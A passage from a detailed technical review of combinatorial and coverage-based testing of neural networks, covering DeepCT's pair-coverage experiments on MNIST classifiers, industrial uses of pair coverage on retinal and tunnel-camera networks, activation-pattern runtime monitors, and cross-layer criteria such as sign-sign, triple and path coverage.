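Ma and colleagues began with 1,000 test images that the networks classified correctly. They made 10,000 noisy copies of each, changing every pixel at random by at most 0.15. The three-layer network misclassified at least one noisy copy of 194 images, and the five-layer network did so for 178. These groups shared 106 images, so together they contained 266. The researchers removed all of them because images misclassified under noise tend to yield many adversarial examples and would have inflated the results. They drew 50 of the remaining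 734 images at random and ran DeepCT on them with pairs as targets. The figures are averages over the 50 images, and coverage is for all hidden layers together.

| Network | Method | Tests per image | Sparse coverage (%) | Dense coverage (%) | Adversarial tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer | Random noise | 10,000 | 2.28 | 34.95 | 0 |
| Three-layer | DeepCT | 8,032 | 93.62 | 98.23 | 9.91 |
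| Five-layer | Random noise | 10,000 | 1.18 | 32.56 | 0 |
| Five-layer | DeepCT | 13,351 | 97.81 | 99.21 | 9.98 |

The two zeros were certain in advance because the 50 images came from a pool containing only images on which noise had failed. On the original 1,000 images, noise succeeded for nearly one in five.

DeepCT's result in the comparison is more reliable. These 50 images were harder than average, and the search still found errors for all 50 in both networks. Given that result, it would probably succeed on at least 94 percent of the other images in the pool. The search with noise failed on these images even though errors existed, which illustrates why a failed search does not prove robustness.

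Ten percent of the 8,032 tests is about 800 adversarial examples around a single digit, but these may reveal fewer separate weaknesses, since many may cross the same stretch of decision boundary and give the same wrong answer. Ma and colleagues do not say how varied the examples were, or whether an image that needed a pixel change above 0.15 still counted towards coverage. If such images did count, part of the gap in coverage arises because the search could go further from the seed than the noise could.

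### Most of the errors came late

The published results give running totals after each layer. Subtracting each total from the next gives the approximate yield of each layer:

| Network | Layer searched | New images | Adversarial among them | Dense coverage afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer | 1 | 4,073 | 12 (0.3%) | 81.56 |
| Three-layer | 2 | 2,695 | 135 (5%) | 91.98 |
| Three-layer | 3 | 1,264 | 649 (51%) | 98.23 |
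| Five-layer | 1 | 8,547 | 160 (2%) | 75.10 |
| Five-layer | 2 | 3,026 | 249 (8%) | 87.52 |
| Five-layer | 3 | 1,556 | 752 (48%) | 99.05 |
| Five-layer | 4 | 88 | 75 (85%) | 99.11 |
| Five-layer | 5 | 134 | 97 (72%) | 99.21 |

The counts are rough, because they treat averages over 50 images as if they came from one image, but the pattern is too strong for this to change it. Coverage and errors rose at different times. In the three-layer network, searching the first layer raised dense coverage from its minimum of 25 percent to 81.56 percent, about three quarters of the total gain, but found less than 2 percent of the adversarial examples. Searching the third layer added six percentage points of coverage and found more than 80 percent of the adversarial examples. If filling cells exposed errors, searching the first layer should have found many more of them.

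Much of the coverage was also a by-product of searching earlier layers. The first layer of the three-layer network holds 45 percent of all pairs, yet sparse coverage reached 60 percent when DeepCT had targeted only that layer. In the five-layer network, at least 93 percent of the pairs in the last two layers were already complete when the search reached them, so it made only 222 new images there.

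Ma and colleagues suggest that some layers may contribute more than others and deserve more intensive testing. They may be right, since neurons near the output influence the answer more directly. But the configurations still missing when the search reaches a late layer are those that thousands of earlier images did not produce. Producing them may take bigger changes to the image, and bigger changes cause more misclassifications whatever their target. The published results don't give the size of the changes by layer, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

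The results of Sun and colleagues don't settle the question either. They used a different criterion, which pairs a neuron with one in the next layer. In their MNIST networks, most adversarial examples came from the middle layers. In a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs, targets in deeper layers led to adversarial examples with smaller changes. This is some evidence against the idea that such targets succeed only by distorting the image more.

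### Solver against noise

DeepCT differs from the random baseline in its targets and in how it makes images. By a rough calculation, the second difference is very large.

Take a neuron in the first layer with 784 incoming weights, all of the same size w, some positive and some negative. Random noise moves some pixels in the direction that helps to switch the neuron and others in the direction that hinders it, so most of the effect cancels out. If each pixel changes by a random amount between −0.15 and 0.15, the standard deviation of the neuron's weighted sum is

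(0.15 / √3) × √784 × w ≈ 2.4w

A solver can choose the helpful direction for every pixel and shift the sum by

0.15 × 784 × w ≈ 118w

That is about 48 standard deviations. The largest of 10,000 random shifts is typically about four standard deviations, and the largest of a billion would be only about six. The solver's advantage is smaller in practice, because real weights vary in size and a black pixel cannot get any darker, but still very large. This is probably why about four in five neurons never switched under noise, while DeepCT switched nearly all of them.

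The network's final scores are also sums over many inputs, so noise cancels out in them in much the same way. A method that coordinates the pixel changes would therefore probably find more adversarial examples than noise, even if its targets had nothing to do with coverage. The experiment has no comparison that rules this out.

The most useful missing control would use the same solver to target single neurons. One image per neuron, each switching that neuron and no other in its layer, would raise dense coverage to 75 percent, just as changing one software parameter at a time does. This would take at most 160 images in the three-layer network. Only the remaining configuration of each pair, with both neurons switched, requires targeting the pair. Ma and colleagues did not test whether targeting that configuration finds errors that the 160 images would miss.

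Some of the images generated for pair targets will also be adversarial just because there are so many. DeepCT made 8,032 images to fill roughly 13,300 cells in the three-layer network, or fewer than two new cells per image, even though each image produces 4,528 pair configurations. Each image adds so little because the solver looks for the smallest possible change, so the image stays close to the seed and repeats nearly everything the seed already covered.

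### The nearest thing to a control

Sun and colleagues used linear programming with single-neuron targets in their tool for concolic testing, which alternates between running a program on concrete inputs and solving equations for new ones. When the goal was plain neuron coverage, 13.93 percent of the images they generated from MNIST were adversarial, compared with about 10 percent for DeepCT's pairs. Some of the tool's images differed from the original by 1/255 per pixel, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

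The set-ups differ too much to conclude from this that single neurons work better than pairs. The concolic experiment counted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, twice DeepCT's limit, and that alone could explain the higher rate. It also used a different network and began from one random seed, without filtering for fragile images. It built each new image from whichever earlier image came closest to meeting the target, whereas DeepCT always goes back to the seed.

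The rates within this line of work vary too much to be a good basis for ranking criteria. In the concolic experiment, neuron coverage gave 13.93 percent on MNIST and 0.79 percent on CIFAR-10. The criterion that pairs neurons in adjacent layers gave 0.02 percent on MNIST, but *Testing Deep Neural Networks* reported between 5.8 and 18.9 percent for the same criterion across ten MNIST networks. Since the rate for one criterion can differ by a factor of several hundred between two experiments on the same dataset, the network, the seeds and the permitted distance probably affect it more than the choice of criterion does.

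The 13.93 percent result shows that a solver can find many adversarial examples without pair targets, so DeepCT's 10 percent is not in itself evidence that combinations of neurons matter.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would keep the solver, the networks and the seed images the same and change only the target:

| Target given to the solver | What a comparison with DeepCT would measure |
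|---|---|
| Single neurons in a state not yet covered | Whether combining neurons helps |
| Pair configurations picked at random, ticked or not | Whether looking for missing ones helps |
| Missing triples | Whether a larger t helps |
| A higher score for a wrong class | Whether neuron targets are worth using at all |

Each version should get the same computing time and run on all 1,000 original images, including the 266 fragile ones. The comparison should count the seed images broken, since a percentage of tests depends on how many harmless images a method produces. The limit on pixel changes should be tighter than 0.15, because DeepCT broke every image at that distance, so no other method could have beaten it and several might have tied.

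The experiment would also need a standard attack for comparison. A gradient attack calculates how each pixel affects the network's error, then changes all the pixels in the direction that increases it. It needs no coverage table and usually takes a fraction of a second per image. Small digit classifiers trained without a defence are easy to fool this way, so such an attack would probably have caused errors on most or all of the 50 images too. If so, DeepCT would need another advantage to justify hours of solving, such as finding a wider variety of errors.

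Harel-Canada and colleagues made this sort of comparison for single neurons, in work that Yang, Shi and colleagues set out to replicate in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term that rewards neuron coverage to a gradient attack called PGD, which made the attack worse at finding adversarial examples. Because the attack was otherwise the same, the coverage term had to be responsible. The same design would work for pairs, with a term that rewards missing pair configurations.

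### Only pairs

The preprint cites Kuhn and colleagues' finding that small combinations of conditions account for most software failures, and suggests that something similar may hold for neural networks. An experiment with t = 2 alone cannot show this. The experiment would also need to test at least t = 1, to see what pairs add, and t = 3, to see what they miss. Ma and colleagues leave the effect of t to future work.

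No one worked out which neuron states DeepCT's adversarial examples depended on, as Kuhn and colleagues had worked out the conditions behind software failures. Altering an image to target one pair of neurons changes many pixels and may switch other neurons too, so the misclassification may be unrelated to the targeted pair. One way to check would be to produce the same configuration from many other seeds and see whether errors are more common than when either neuron switches alone.

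### No replication so far

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the DeepCT experiment, on the same networks or larger ones. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review from the same year as the preprint, noted that DeepCT's effectiveness on large, complex networks "remains to be seen". Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, still list DeepCT's restriction to pairs and the difficulty of scaling it up as its main limitations. The preprint calls the solver's scalability a big concern and says another method of generating images could replace the solver.

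Related work has gone in other directions. *Variable Strength Combinatorial Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is a four-page workshop paper on a variant. In combinatorial testing, "variable strength" means that t can differ from one group of parameters to another. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) reviews combinatorial testing alongside other techniques, and its MNIST experiments include rotating, shifting, shearing and zooming the digits.

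Studies in this field often lack controls. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, 36 studies of test generators reported how many inputs or error-revealing inputs their method produced. Only eight tested the effect of the coverage guidance itself, and DeepCT was not one of them.

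## What does pair coverage say about a trained network?

DeepCT used missing configurations as targets for new tests. Development teams have also used pair coverage without searching for new tests. They run their existing images through a network and use the score to try to learn about the network or the data. Sahu and colleagues (2020) describe two such industrial projects, one on retinal images and one on tunnel cameras. Both used the Neural Network Dependability Kit, a free toolbox from the Bavarian research institute fortiss. According to fortiss' *Software nn-dependabilit-kit*, it combines dependability metrics with a formal reasoning engine and a runtime monitor. One of its metrics, k-activation, is dense pair coverage when k = 2.

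In both projects, the score depended mostly on how many neurons took both states over the set of images, and very little on which states occurred together.

### Retinal images

The first network screens images of the retina for disease. Its initial version had a layer of 2,048 neurons, and images of diseased eyes covered 83.9 percent of that layer's pair configurations. The researchers then tried a new layer of 512 neurons and measured pair coverage at several points in training.

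| Layer | Pair coverage (%) | Neurons that switched |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 neurons, initial version | 83.9 | at least about 1,700 |
| 512 neurons, epoch 1 | 36.1 | about 103 to 130 |
| 512 neurons, epoch 20 | 64.4 | at least about 310 |
| 512 neurons, epoch 110 | 33.8 | 88 |

The study misprints the last percentage, but its counts (176,847 of 523,264 configurations) give 33.8%. The right-hand column is not in the study but can be calculated from the scores.

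Suppose a share p of the neurons switched between their two states and the rest stayed in one. The images then covered (1 + p)/2 of all single-neuron states. Pair coverage is highest if every combination of the observed states occurs, at about the square of that fraction, (1 + p)²/4. It is lowest if the switching neurons all switch together, at about (1 + 2p − p²)/4. Any pair score therefore restricts how many neurons can have switched.

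For epoch 110 no estimate is necessary, because Sahu and colleagues also give the single-neuron count. The images produced 600 of the 1,024 possible states. Each of the 512 neurons must show at least one state, so 600 − 512 = 88 neurons showed both, and 424 stayed the same for every image. These two numbers almost fix the pair score:

| Pairs in which | Number of pairs | Fewest configurations | Most configurations |
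|---|---|---|---|
| neither neuron switched | 89,676 | 89,676 | 89,676 |
| one neuron switched | 37,312 | 74,624 | 74,624 |
| both neurons switched | 3,828 | 7,656 | 15,312 |
| Total | 130,816 | 171,956 | 179,612 |

The number of neurons that switched, 88, is enough on its own to place pair coverage between 32.9 and 34.3 percent. The pair table puts it at 33.8 percent. Only the 3,828 pairs in the third row, 3 percent of the total, can show anything about how neurons combine. Of the 15,312 configurations possible for these pairs, 12,547 occurred, or 82 percent.

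The score was only 33.8 percent mainly because most neurons in the layer never switched, which accounts for 99 percent of the 346,417 missing configurations. The neurons that did switch appeared in most of their possible combinations, so a team trying to raise the score by finding unusual combinations of features would have had fewer than 3,000 configurations to look for.

### Was the fall a sign of spare capacity?

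The team took the fall in coverage to mean that the network had more capacity than it needed, so they pruned it by 74 percent, removing parts that contributed little. Accuracy fell only from 0.770 to 0.769.

This result fits the team's explanation, and the single-neuron count suggests why. A neuron that is off for every image always outputs zero, so deleting it changes nothing for those images. A neuron that is on for every image also counts as one that never switched, but it passes its weighted sum to the next layer each time, so deleting it could change many answers. Pair coverage doesn't distinguish between the two, since a pair that is always (off, off) and a pair that is always (on, on) each show one of the four possible configurations. To decide what to prune, a team needs the states of the individual neurons, which are available without a pair table.

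The experiment also lacks a comparison with pruning at epoch 20, when at least 310 neurons were switching. Networks often tolerate heavy pruning, so this one might have kept its accuracy then too. If so, the fall in coverage would not explain why pruning was safe.

Another possible explanation is that the network had learned to treat similar images alike. Cheng and colleagues proposed a second metric alongside k-activation to check for this. It groups images of a single scenario by the number of neurons they activate, then gives the share of images that are more than one group away from the largest group. A high value is a reason to investigate, because images of the same scenario should activate similar numbers of neurons. Variety within a scenario is thus a warning sign under this metric, even though variety raises the k-activation score. When a team measures pair coverage on a single class,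 as with the 83.9 percent for diseased eyes, a fall may therefore be an improvement.

Measuring only one class can also lead to pruning useful neurons. A neuron that is on for every healthy eye and off for every diseased one would be the most useful neuron in the layer, yet it would never switch if the images showed only diseased eyes. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the pruning removed few neurons of this kind.

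Other studies of training give no standard curve to compare with this rise and fall. Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions with different activation patterns on flat slices through the input space of small MNIST networks. The count dipped slightly early in training and then recovered. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2020) reports that the number of regions immediately around individual data points fell for several epochs and then rose, the reverse of the retinal scores. The findings are compatible because regions can multiply where there are no images, and pair coverage reflects only the regions that contain images. Even so, a fall in coverage is not a known symptom of excess capacity, and the retinal network is a single case.

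### Tunnel cameras

The layer tested in the second project had 255 channels. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions in the image, and here each channel counts as one on/off parameter. The channels form 32,385 pairs with four configurations each, or 129,540 configurations in total. 40 images covered 25.39 percent of these configurations, and 509 images covered 25.58 percent.

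The floor of 25 percent, which any single image reaches, accounts for 32,385 of these configurations. The other 39 images added only 508, and this number is enough to work out what happened, although Sahu and colleagues do not do so:

- If one channel switches, it forms a new configuration with each of the other 254, which adds 254.
- If two channels switch, their pairs with the other 253 add 506, and the pair they form together adds one to three more, for a total of 507 to 509.
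- If three channels switch, they add at least 759.

So exactly two of the 255 channels switched, and together they produced three of their four configurations. With 509 images, three channels switched, because the score is above 25.39 percent, the most that two channels can give, and below 25.78 percent, the least that four can give. The 469 additional images made one more channel switch.

A channel may stay in one state because the images were too similar, which is plausible for cameras that always point at the same stretch of road, or because of where the threshold is. If a channel's output ranges from 3 to 40, for example, a threshold of zero hides all of that variation. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of monitoring methods, describes setting the threshold at a percentile of the observed values instead. With the median as the threshold, almost any channel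 whose output varied would switch states. If all 255 did, the same 40 images would cover at least 50 percent of the pair configurations.

The team could distinguish between the two explanations by running a few hundred unrelated photographs through the network. If the channels still did not switch, the threshold or the network would be responsible, and collecting more tunnel images would not help.

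### Whole patterns as an alarm

The same on/off states have another use once a network is in operation. Instead of asking which configurations the tests have missed, a monitor asks whether a new image has produced a pattern that the training images never did. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, introduced the method, and it works as follows:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again.
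2. For each class, store the activation patterns of the correctly classified images in one layer near the output.
3. Add every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of neurons whose states differ, so (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0) are at distance 2. The enlarged set is the "comfort zone" of the class.
4. In operation, look up the pattern of each new image in the comfort zone of the class that the network has chosen. If it is not there, raise a warning.

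In a network with one hidden layer, the Hamming distance between two inputs' activation patterns is the number of neuron boundaries that a straight line between the inputs crosses (*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, 2026). According to the overview of monitoring methods, this interpretation no longer holds if a monitor uses more than one bit per neuron.

A monitor of whole patterns is stricter than one based on pairs, because an image with a new pair configuration always has a new pattern, but an image with a new pattern may have no new pair configuration. In the example of three switches and four tests, the setting with all switches on is a new pattern, although the tests have already covered each of its pairs. A pattern monitor that allows a Hamming distance of 1 would also accept this setting, since it differs from one of the tests in a single switch. In a layer of 40 neurons,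 allowing a distance of up to 2 means that the comfort zone includes 820 other patterns around each stored one.

The 2018 experiments used a 40-neuron layer in a network for MNIST digits and 21 neurons in a network for German traffic signs, where the monitor covered only stop signs. They used only 21 neurons partly because the binary decision diagram that stores the patterns can handle only about 200.

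| Network | Distance allowed | Images flagged (%) | Errors among flagged images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66 | 10.70 |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01 | 21.89 |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60 | 31.66 |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92 | 10.13 |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.00 | 19.44 |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08 | 41.17 |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58 | 54.54 |

A larger comfort zone makes each warning more reliable but lets more errors through. The digit network misclassified 119 of the 10,000 images in the standard test set. The monitor flagged 82 of these errors at distance 0, 44 at distance 1 and 19 at distance 2. The stop-sign results look better, but they seem to come from only 240 images, judging by the percentages. On that basis, raising the distance from 0 to 3 cut the flagged images from 79 to 11 and the errors among them from eight to six.

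Sahu and colleagues obtained a much weaker result. In their monitoring table, 27 of 3,483 images had an unseen pattern, and only nine of those were among the network's 784 errors, so the monitor missed 99 percent of the errors. The flagged images were also only somewhat more likely to be errors. A third of them were, compared with 22.5 percent of all images, and this difference could be chance, since 27 images picked at random would include nine or more errors about 13 percent of the time. In the digit network, by contrast, a flagged image was at least nine times as likely as an average one to be an error.

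An unseen pattern shows that an image is unfamiliar to the network, not that it is hard to classify. An eye with faint signs of disease could produce the same pattern as hundreds of healthy eyes in the training set, and the monitor would give no warning. Monitors can also give false alarms. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng names false alarms caused by slight changes to the input as an obstacle to using such monitors. He calculates how far a small change could move each neuron's value and allows for that when building the monitor.

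### More recent monitors

Later methods mostly keep the activation patterns but use them less rigidly. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, store patterns from several layers and calculate the Hamming distance between a new image's pattern and the most similar stored pattern in each layer. An out-of-distribution image comes from a different source than the training data or is of a different kind.

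In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) use the patterns only to group images. In a fully connected network, they sort the training images of each class into clusters with similar patterns. For each cluster, they record the lowest and highest value of each monitored quantity, and these ranges form a box. The anomaly score of a new image is the number of its values that fall outside the best-fitting box. In networks with channels, they replace the on/off state with the fraction of positions where the channel is active. A measure like this might have suited the tunnel network, since a channel can go from 10 to 60 percent active without being completely off.

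They report the AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one, where chance is 50 percent. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against clearly different images, such as digits and textures, boxes built from activation fractions (how often each channel is active) reached 95.8 percent, compared with 94.3 for boxes built from the channels' minimum values and 93.3 for maximum values. For a CIFAR-100 network tested against similar-looking photographs, activation fractions scored lowest, at 72.1 percent, compared with 77.9 for minimum values and 75.8 for maximum values. Activation fractions seem useful for detecting a different kind of picture, but they are less useful for detecting an unfamiliar object in a familiar kind of picture.

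*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool for predicting errors directly. The tool learns rules from images that the network classified correctly and incorrectly, then uses them to label the network's answers on new images as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Each rule is a configuration of more than two neurons. One rule for the digit 2, for example, specifies the states of 15 of the 32 neurons in a layer. Of the new images that matched this rule, 94.7 percent were 2s that the network classified correctly, but the rule matched only 18.4 percent of the correctly classified 2s.

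Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, using photographs of cars and trucks. These rules set limits on activation values instead of using on/off states. Gopinath and colleagues see potential in the results, but the rules did no better than guessing. The published percentages imply a test set with 100 correct and 49 incorrect answers. The rule for incorrect answers matched 11 images, and CLIP had answered four of them incorrectly, or 36 percent, compared with 33 percent for the whole set. The rule for correct answers was right 67 percent of the time, the same as the share of correct answers in the set.

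Some monitors now use activation values instead of on/off states. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026), for example, trains a second network to predict misclassifications from how these values change from layer to layer.

### A property of the network and the images together

Pair coverage depends on both the network and the images, so it can't measure the quality of the test images alone. On the same images, the retinal layer's coverage fell from 64.4 percent at epoch 20 to 33.8 percent at epoch 110 because training had changed the network's weights.

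Coverage depends just as much on what the images show. In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) recorded the activations of three small networks for 100 images of each digit. The activations were similar for images of the same digit and visibly different across digits. A set of only 7s will therefore tend to cover fewer configurations than an equally large set with all ten digits. The style of the images also has an effect. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that artistic renditions of king penguins activated many more neurons in the image classifier InceptionV3 than ordinary photographs did.

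To evaluate the tests, a team has to keep the network, layer and threshold fixed and change only the images. The training set is a natural reference because any configuration its images produce is possible in that network. If the test images never produce that configuration, the gap is in the tests. This comparison also handles neurons that never switch. In the retinal layer, those neurons would have accounted for nearly all of the missing configurations, and perhaps no test images could have produced those configurations.

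## Which other combinations inside a network have been measured?

Pairs of neurons in one layer are the simplest combinations to count, but they don't show how one layer affects the next, so several researchers have grouped neurons from different layers. Others have stayed within one layer but used only a few influential neurons, or replaced the neurons with features calculated from the whole layer.

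### What same-layer pairs leave out

A network with two inputs, x and y, and three small layers is enough to show the gap:

- a1 = ReLU(x) and a2 = ReLU(y)
- b = ReLU(a1 + a2 − 1.5)
- c = ReLU(b − 1)

| Test | x | y | a1 | a2 | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | on | off | off | off |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | off | on | on | off |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | on | on | on | on |
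| 5 | −1 | 1 | off | on | off | off |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | on | on | on | off |

Only the first layer contains a pair, and the first four tests produce all four of its configurations, so pair coverage is already 100 percent before tests 5 and 6. But those two tests show that a1 affects b, because with y fixed at 1, raising x turns on a1, and b with it. A tester who stopped after the first four tests might conclude that a1 has no effect on b, since in those tests b is on exactly when a2 is on.

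### One neuron flipping another

The sign-sign criterion of Sun and colleagues is meant for this kind of gap. They adapted it from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a rule that aviation guidance applies to the most critical flight software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program acts only if (p > 3 or q = 0) and r ≠ 4. Four tests are enough:

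| Test | p > 3 | q = 0 | r ≠ 4 | Program acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | false | true | false | no |
| Second | true | false | true | yes |
| Third | false | false | true | no |
| Fourth | false | true | true | yes |

The second and third tests differ only in whether p > 3, the third and fourth only in whether q = 0, and the first and fourth only in whether r ≠ 4. The outcome changes within each pair. Trying every combination of the three conditions would take eight tests.

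Sun and colleagues treat each neuron in a network as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Two tests cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if both neurons change state from one test to the other while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its state. The score is the share of these neuron pairs that the tests cover.

The small network has three pairs: a1 and b, a2 and b, and b and c. Tests 1 and 3 cover a2 and b, and tests 1 and 4 cover b and c. No two of the first four tests cover a1 and b. Adding test 5 covers that pair, because a1 and b both switch between tests 4 and 5 while a2 stays on.

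This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Between tests 5 and 4, a2 stays on but its activation rises from 1 to 2, which would have turned b on without any contribution from a1. MC/DC avoids this problem because a condition is either true or false, whereas a neuron that stays on can still change its output by any amount.

The worked example that Sun and colleagues give for their criterion has the same weakness. The earlier neuron switches off, and the later neuron's weighted sum falls from 0.8 to −14, so the pair counts as covered. But a second neuron in the earlier layer, which officially keeps its state, goes from 0 to 2 and has a weight of −7. It accounts for 14 of the total drop of 14.8. If the first neuron had not switched at all, the sum would still have fallen to −13.2. (The second neuron keeps its state only because Sun and colleagues count a weighted sum of exactly zero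 as on.)

They add three further criteria for changes that do not involve switching. The adversarial shares below are averages over their ten MNIST networks.

| Criterion | Earlier layer | Later neuron | Coverage reached (%) | Adversarial tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | One neuron switches | Switches | 86.7–100 | 9.8 |
| Value-sign | No neuron switches | Switches | 99.1–100 | 8.3 |
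| Sign-value | One neuron switches | Keeps its state but changes in value | 98.3–100 | 4.2 |
| Value-value | No neuron switches | Keeps its state but changes in value | 93.9–100 | 10.2 |

The value-value tests were adversarial slightly more often than the sign-sign tests, although neither the targeted neuron nor any neuron in the earlier layer switched in them. The later neuron's value had to at least double for sign-value and grow fivefold for value-value, which may explain why value-value did better than sign-value. Even so, the table gives no reason to think that switching causes the errors.

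The number of adjacent pairs is manageable. DeepCT's smaller network, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons, has 4,096 pairs between its hidden layers (64 × 32 + 32 × 64). Sun and colleagues also tried keeping only the ten largest weights into each neuron, and coverage and the share of adversarial examples stayed about the same. Doing this in DeepCT's smaller network would reduce the 4,096 pairs to 960.

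Linear programming was too slow for VGG16, a large photograph classifier, so a gradient search replaced it. The tests used 2,000 sampled pairs of randomly chosen groups of neurons instead of single neurons. With groups of up to 0.1 percent of a layer, 10.5 percent of the tests were adversarial, compared with 14.6 percent for groups of up to 1 percent. The larger groups also needed larger changes to the image.

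Sign-sign coverage is hard to use for grading an existing set of photographs. Two photographs rarely differ in the state of exactly one neuron in a layer, so even a large and varied set would probably score close to zero. The criterion is practical mainly when a program can generate the second image of each pair to meet this condition.

### Triples across two layers

Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, proposed measuring combinations within a layer and links between layers at the same time. They objected that DeepCT ignores the links and that sign-sign coverage ignores the combinations. They used triples of two neurons from one layer and one from the next. A triple is complete when each of its three pairs of neurons has appeared in all four configurations.

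There are 12 pair configurations of a1, a2 and b, and the first four tests produce ten of them. Test 5 produces another, a2 on with b off. The last, a2 off with b on, requires x above 1.5 and y at most 0, for example x = 2 and y = −1.

The measure counts a triple of neurons as covered once every pair within it is covered, even if the three neurons have not gone through all eight of their joint settings, so it records less than its name suggests. Sekhon and Fleming count 651,720 triples in LeNet-5, a digit classifier. That total fits a count with one unit per channel in the convolutional layers, which would put 599,760 of the triples between two layers of 120 and 84 neurons. Those triples contain only 17,220 different pairs. A table of the pairs would record the same information in much less space, although updating the coverage already took only about two seconds on average.

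They tested the criterion on three digit classifiers from the LeNet family:

| Tests | Neuron coverage (%) | Triple coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random images | 30.5 | 8.9 |
| 550 generated images | 98.5 | 31 |

The 8.9 percent is below the 25 percent floor for pair configurations only because the score ignores incomplete combinations.

Triple coverage leaves more room for improvement than neuron coverage, but some of the uncovered combinations may be unreachable. In LeNet-1, the smallest of the three networks, most images turned every neuron on, and 550 tests reached only 11.6 percent triple coverage. Neurons that rarely switch keep the score low here, as they did in the tunnel-camera network.

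Of the 550 generated images, 483 (87.8 percent) revealed what Sekhon and Fleming call corner-case behaviour. They compare this with at most 11 percent for sign-sign coverage and its variants and less than 10 percent for DeepCT. The comparison is not valid. Their images counted as corner cases when the three networks disagreed, and the program changed only the images' brightness. It also accepted starting images on which the networks already disagreed, so some of the 483 needed no search. Sekhon and Fleming themselves criticise disagreement as a test for errors, because it marks some correct answers as wrong and misses mistakes that all the networks share.

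### Paths through the network

Path coverage extends the idea across layers. Guo and colleagues describe DeepPath, a 2019 method that defines a path as a sequence of neurons in successive layers. Each neuron in the path is on or off, and a test covers a path state if it produces exactly that pattern of on and off values. A path of l neurons has 2^l states, and each state is an l-way combination of values from neurons in different layers.

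The small network has two full-length paths, a1–b–c and a2–b–c, with eight states each. Test 6 puts the first path in the state (on, on, off) for the first time. Earlier tests had already produced both halves of this state, since a1 and b are on together in test 4, and b is on with c off in test 3. No measure based on pairs registers anything new in test 6:

| Measure | After tests 1–4 | After test 5 | After test 6 |
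|---|---|---|---|
| Same-layer pair configurations | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Pair configurations in the triple | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Sign-sign pairs | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Path states | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

Path coverage in this network cannot exceed 12 of 16, because c cannot be on while b is off. Impossible combinations are probably more common across layers than within a layer, since later neurons are calculated directly from earlier ones.

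The number of states also grows quickly with path length. The hidden layers of DeepCT's smaller network contain 64 × 32 × 64 = 131,072 paths, with slightly over a million states in total. Another layer of 64 neurons would multiply the number of states by 128. One way to reduce this number is to follow only the paths that matter most for the network's answer, which requires a way of judging how much each neuron matters.

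### A few important neurons with finer states

Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, applied such a judgement within a single layer. They ignore most of the neurons and examine the rest in more detail than whether each is on or off. Their measure, importance-driven coverage, takes four steps.

The first step is relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's answers. It starts with the score that the network gives its answer and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it:

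R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik) R_k

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, w_jk is its weight into neuron k of the next layer, and R_k is the relevance of neuron k. The inner sum runs over all the neurons that feed k. (The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

For example, suppose an output neuron has a relevance of 5 and receives input from two neurons. The first has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1, so it contributes 1 and receives a relevance of 1. The second has an activation of 2 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 4 and receives a relevance of 4. The second neuron is more important, but a measure based on activation alone would rank the first higher. Each layer's relevances add up to the same total.

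In the second step, the program adds up each neuron's relevance over the training images and keeps the m neurons with the highest totals in one layer, usually the last hidden layer.

The third step uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to group the activations that each chosen neuron produced in training into clusters of nearby values. To choose the number of clusters, the program compares how close each value is to its own cluster and to the next nearest one. In the experiments, this gave between two and four clusters per neuron.

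Finally, the program assigns each test's activations to the nearest cluster centres and records the combination. If one neuron has clusters centred on 0 and 4, and another on 0, 3 and 9, there are six possible combinations. A test with activations of 3.5 and 2 covers the combination (4, 3). The score is the share of all possible combinations that the tests cover.

This amounts to exhaustive testing of one group of m neurons, where DeepCT covers every small group in a layer. If each neuron has c clusters, there are c^m combinations:

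| Neurons chosen | 2 clusters each | 3 clusters each | 4 clusters each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 65,536 |
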